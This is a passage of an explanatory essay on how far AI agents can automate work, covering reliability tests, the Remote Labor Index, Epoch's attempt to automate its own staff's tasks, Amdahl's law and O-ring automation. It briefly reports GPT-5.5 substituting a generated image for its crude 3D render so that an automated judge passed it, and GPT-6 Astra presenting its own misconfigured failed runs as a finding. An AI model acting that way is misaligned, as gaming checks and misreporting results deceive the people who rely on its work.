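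That result lies between two extremes. A model with a 60 percent chance of success on every task would pass all eight attempts only 1.7 percent of the time. A model that always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest would pass all eight attempts on 60 percent of the tasks if it scored 60 percent on a single attempt. A company would much prefer the second model, because the company could learn which requests to send straight to a person, which it couldn't do if failures were random.

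In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models are more dependable as well as more accurate. They drew tasks from τ-bench and from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and gave 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five attempts at each. They also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random and asked the models to rate their own confidence. Their overall score averages consistency between attempts, robustness to disturbances, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success.

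Over 24 months of releases, this score improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier. This fits the idea that variety slows automation, though they note that other differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

Most models coped well with tools that failed, but many still had trouble when the same request was worded differently, as when one customer asks to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. The models' confidence ratings became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. An AI needs to make that distinction to escalate the right conversations, so escalation should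 work better for routine requests than for open-ended ones.

Failures can fall quickly even while the score rises slowly. The robustness part, for example, divides a model's success rate under disturbance by its success rate without any. A model that improved from 50 to 90 percent overall would get the same robustness score if disturbances still reduced its success rate by the same proportion, although it would fail a fifth as often. The test is also small. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Even a perfect record on 130 attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3 percent. At that rate, an assistant as busy as Klarna's would make more than 50,000 mistakes a month.

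### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects have no equivalent of the payment-date question. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how many of them AI can complete, using 240 real projects collected mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

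An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the 240 projects, or about six. Clients had paid $1,720 for these and $143,991 for all 240, so the completed projects cost less than half as much on average as the rest. Agents did best on sound effects, logos, report writing and simple web graphics.

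Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection across about 400 evaluations. Some work had more than one fault.

| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Quality below a professional standard | 45.6% |
| Missing or unfinished parts | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. Any client would notice these mistakes at once. Although the projects vary widely, Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking means looking at a picture or using an interactive program.

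The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5 in July, so the best rate rose about sixfold in nine months. Over the same period, the share of projects that the best agent failed fell only about 14 percent, from 97.5 to 84.2 percent. The sixfold rise fits a technology that has begun to work, but an agent that fails 84.2 percent of projects is still far from replacing freelancers.

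Better models account for only part of the rise. The original agents had at most $30 of computing per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They could also use more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic inspected their work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful, which supports the explanation that agents had failed partly because they did not check their work.

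If a client lets Fable 5 try every project at the full $150, then hires a freelancer for the 84.2 percent it fails, the escalation formula gives an average cost of $150 + 0.842 × $633, or $683. That is more than the $633 average for hiring a freelancer directly. With a 15.8 percent success rate, attempts save money only if they cost less than $100 on average, though many probably cost less than the $150 limit. The client also has to check every result, which took evaluators in the original study about 11 minutes each.

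An AI could in principle do that checking as well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on earlier models' work matched people's. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which agents do poorly. Christiano argued that work is easier to automate when people or software can check it with little effort, and software can't yet check much freelance work that way.

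For work as varied as the projects in the Remote Labor Index, the kind of project matters more than its length. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, but in the index, success did not fall at all with the time a project had taken the freelancer. Agents still can't transcribe music or play-test a live game, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

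A score of 100 percent would still not mean that AI could do all remote work. The index leaves out team projects and anything that requires talking with the client, which excludes customer service. Real clients also often change their minds after seeing the first draft. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and similar tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

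### Work at a research group

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on the grading checklists (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

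In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still drew a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both still fell short of the employee standard.

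A model that meets 65 percent of the requirements may still rarely finish a whole task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 1.3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per requirement, it would finish 60 percent of tasks. Automation can therefore look negligible for years and then arrive quickly, even if models improve steadily.

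Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once models can do them lowers the average score, so later scores could stay flat even as AI takes over more of the work.

### The part that people keep

When AI does only part of a job, the part people still do limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose people keep a share *r* of the work, measured in time, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. The job then takes *r* + (1 − *r*)/*s* of its old time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*, however fast the AI is. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and economists often call the slow part a weak link.

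| Share left to people | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

In the customer service example, the AI finished two thirds of the conversations, but staff still worked 59 percent of the original minutes, so the same team could handle at most 1.7 times as many conversations. Anyone who measured *r* by counting conversations would have expected nearly three times as many.

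The limit assumes that the parts of a job are separate. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, considers jobs in which every part affects the value of the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The idea builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so one badly done task spoils the rest. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better.

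Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits an eight-hour day evenly produces 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine takes over one task with quality 2, half the worker's, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and output is still 2 × 8 = 16, so the employer would break even. If the machine matched the worker's quality of 4, output would double to 32, and the worker might well earn more.

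The remaining task then becomes harder to automate, because a second machine has to beat the worker's new quality of 8 instead of 4. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that adding up the parts of a job that AI could do overstates how many jobs it will replace. Their model may help explain why radiologists' pay has risen while software has learned to read more of their scans.

How well the model fits depends on whether extra care is worth paying for. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators rejected a ring that Fable 5 had designed, partly because its prongs were crude. A client would gladly pay a jeweler to spend longer on them, but nobody would pay more for a more careful password reset. Mistakes also spread less in customer service. One bad step in a freelance project can make the rest worthless, but a bad answer to one customer doesn't affect the next, so an employer can automate the easy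 conversations and need fewer agents, as Klarna did.

### Removing the rare cases

Both models assume the job is fixed, but companies can change it. When Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, no robot could reliably travel the aisles of a warehouse and pick out a bottle of shampoo. Kiva's robots carry whole shelves to workers at fixed stations. They drive on a marked grid that people normally stay out of, so they don't have to cope with pedestrians or stray pallets. This design removed most of the long tail and left the hard part, grasping the item, to people.

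Office work allows similar changes. A lender whose customers keep asking to move a payment date can add a button for that to its app. A company that pays thousands of suppliers can refuse handwritten bills and require an online form. These changes make unusual cases routine or eliminate them, so the share of work left to people shrinks even if the AI doesn't improve.

Redesign works best where one company controls the whole process and handles enough cases to pay for the change. Klarna controls its app and its refund rules, whereas Waymo can't tell police officers how to stop traffic. Freelance work is harder to redesign because each client wants something different, although some clients will accept a cheaper standard product, such as a logo from a template. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index held agents to the original brief, so its scores understate how much freelance income AI could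 displace. Redesign also leaves some people worse off. The supplier with the handwritten bill has to learn the form, and a customer whose problem doesn't match any button may no longer have anyone to ask.

### Slow adoption

Companies have taken up AI gradually. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

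These figures are weak evidence of how well AI handles rare cases. A firm may hold back because its records sit in an old system that the AI can't read, because its lawyers haven't approved a contract, or because the owner has never tried a recent model. Redesigning a process takes time even when the software is ready. Differences in the work may explain part of the gap between publishers and other businesses, but they all have access to the same models, so the models' limits can't be the only cause of slow adoption elsewhere.

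Adoption figures could also overstate automation. A business may count as an AI user if one employee asks a chatbot to polish a letter, so adoption could reach 100 percent while people still did nearly all the work. Records of which companies automated a job and then gave part of it back to people, and why, would be much better evidence. Klarna is one such case, and the complaints there were about complicated questions.
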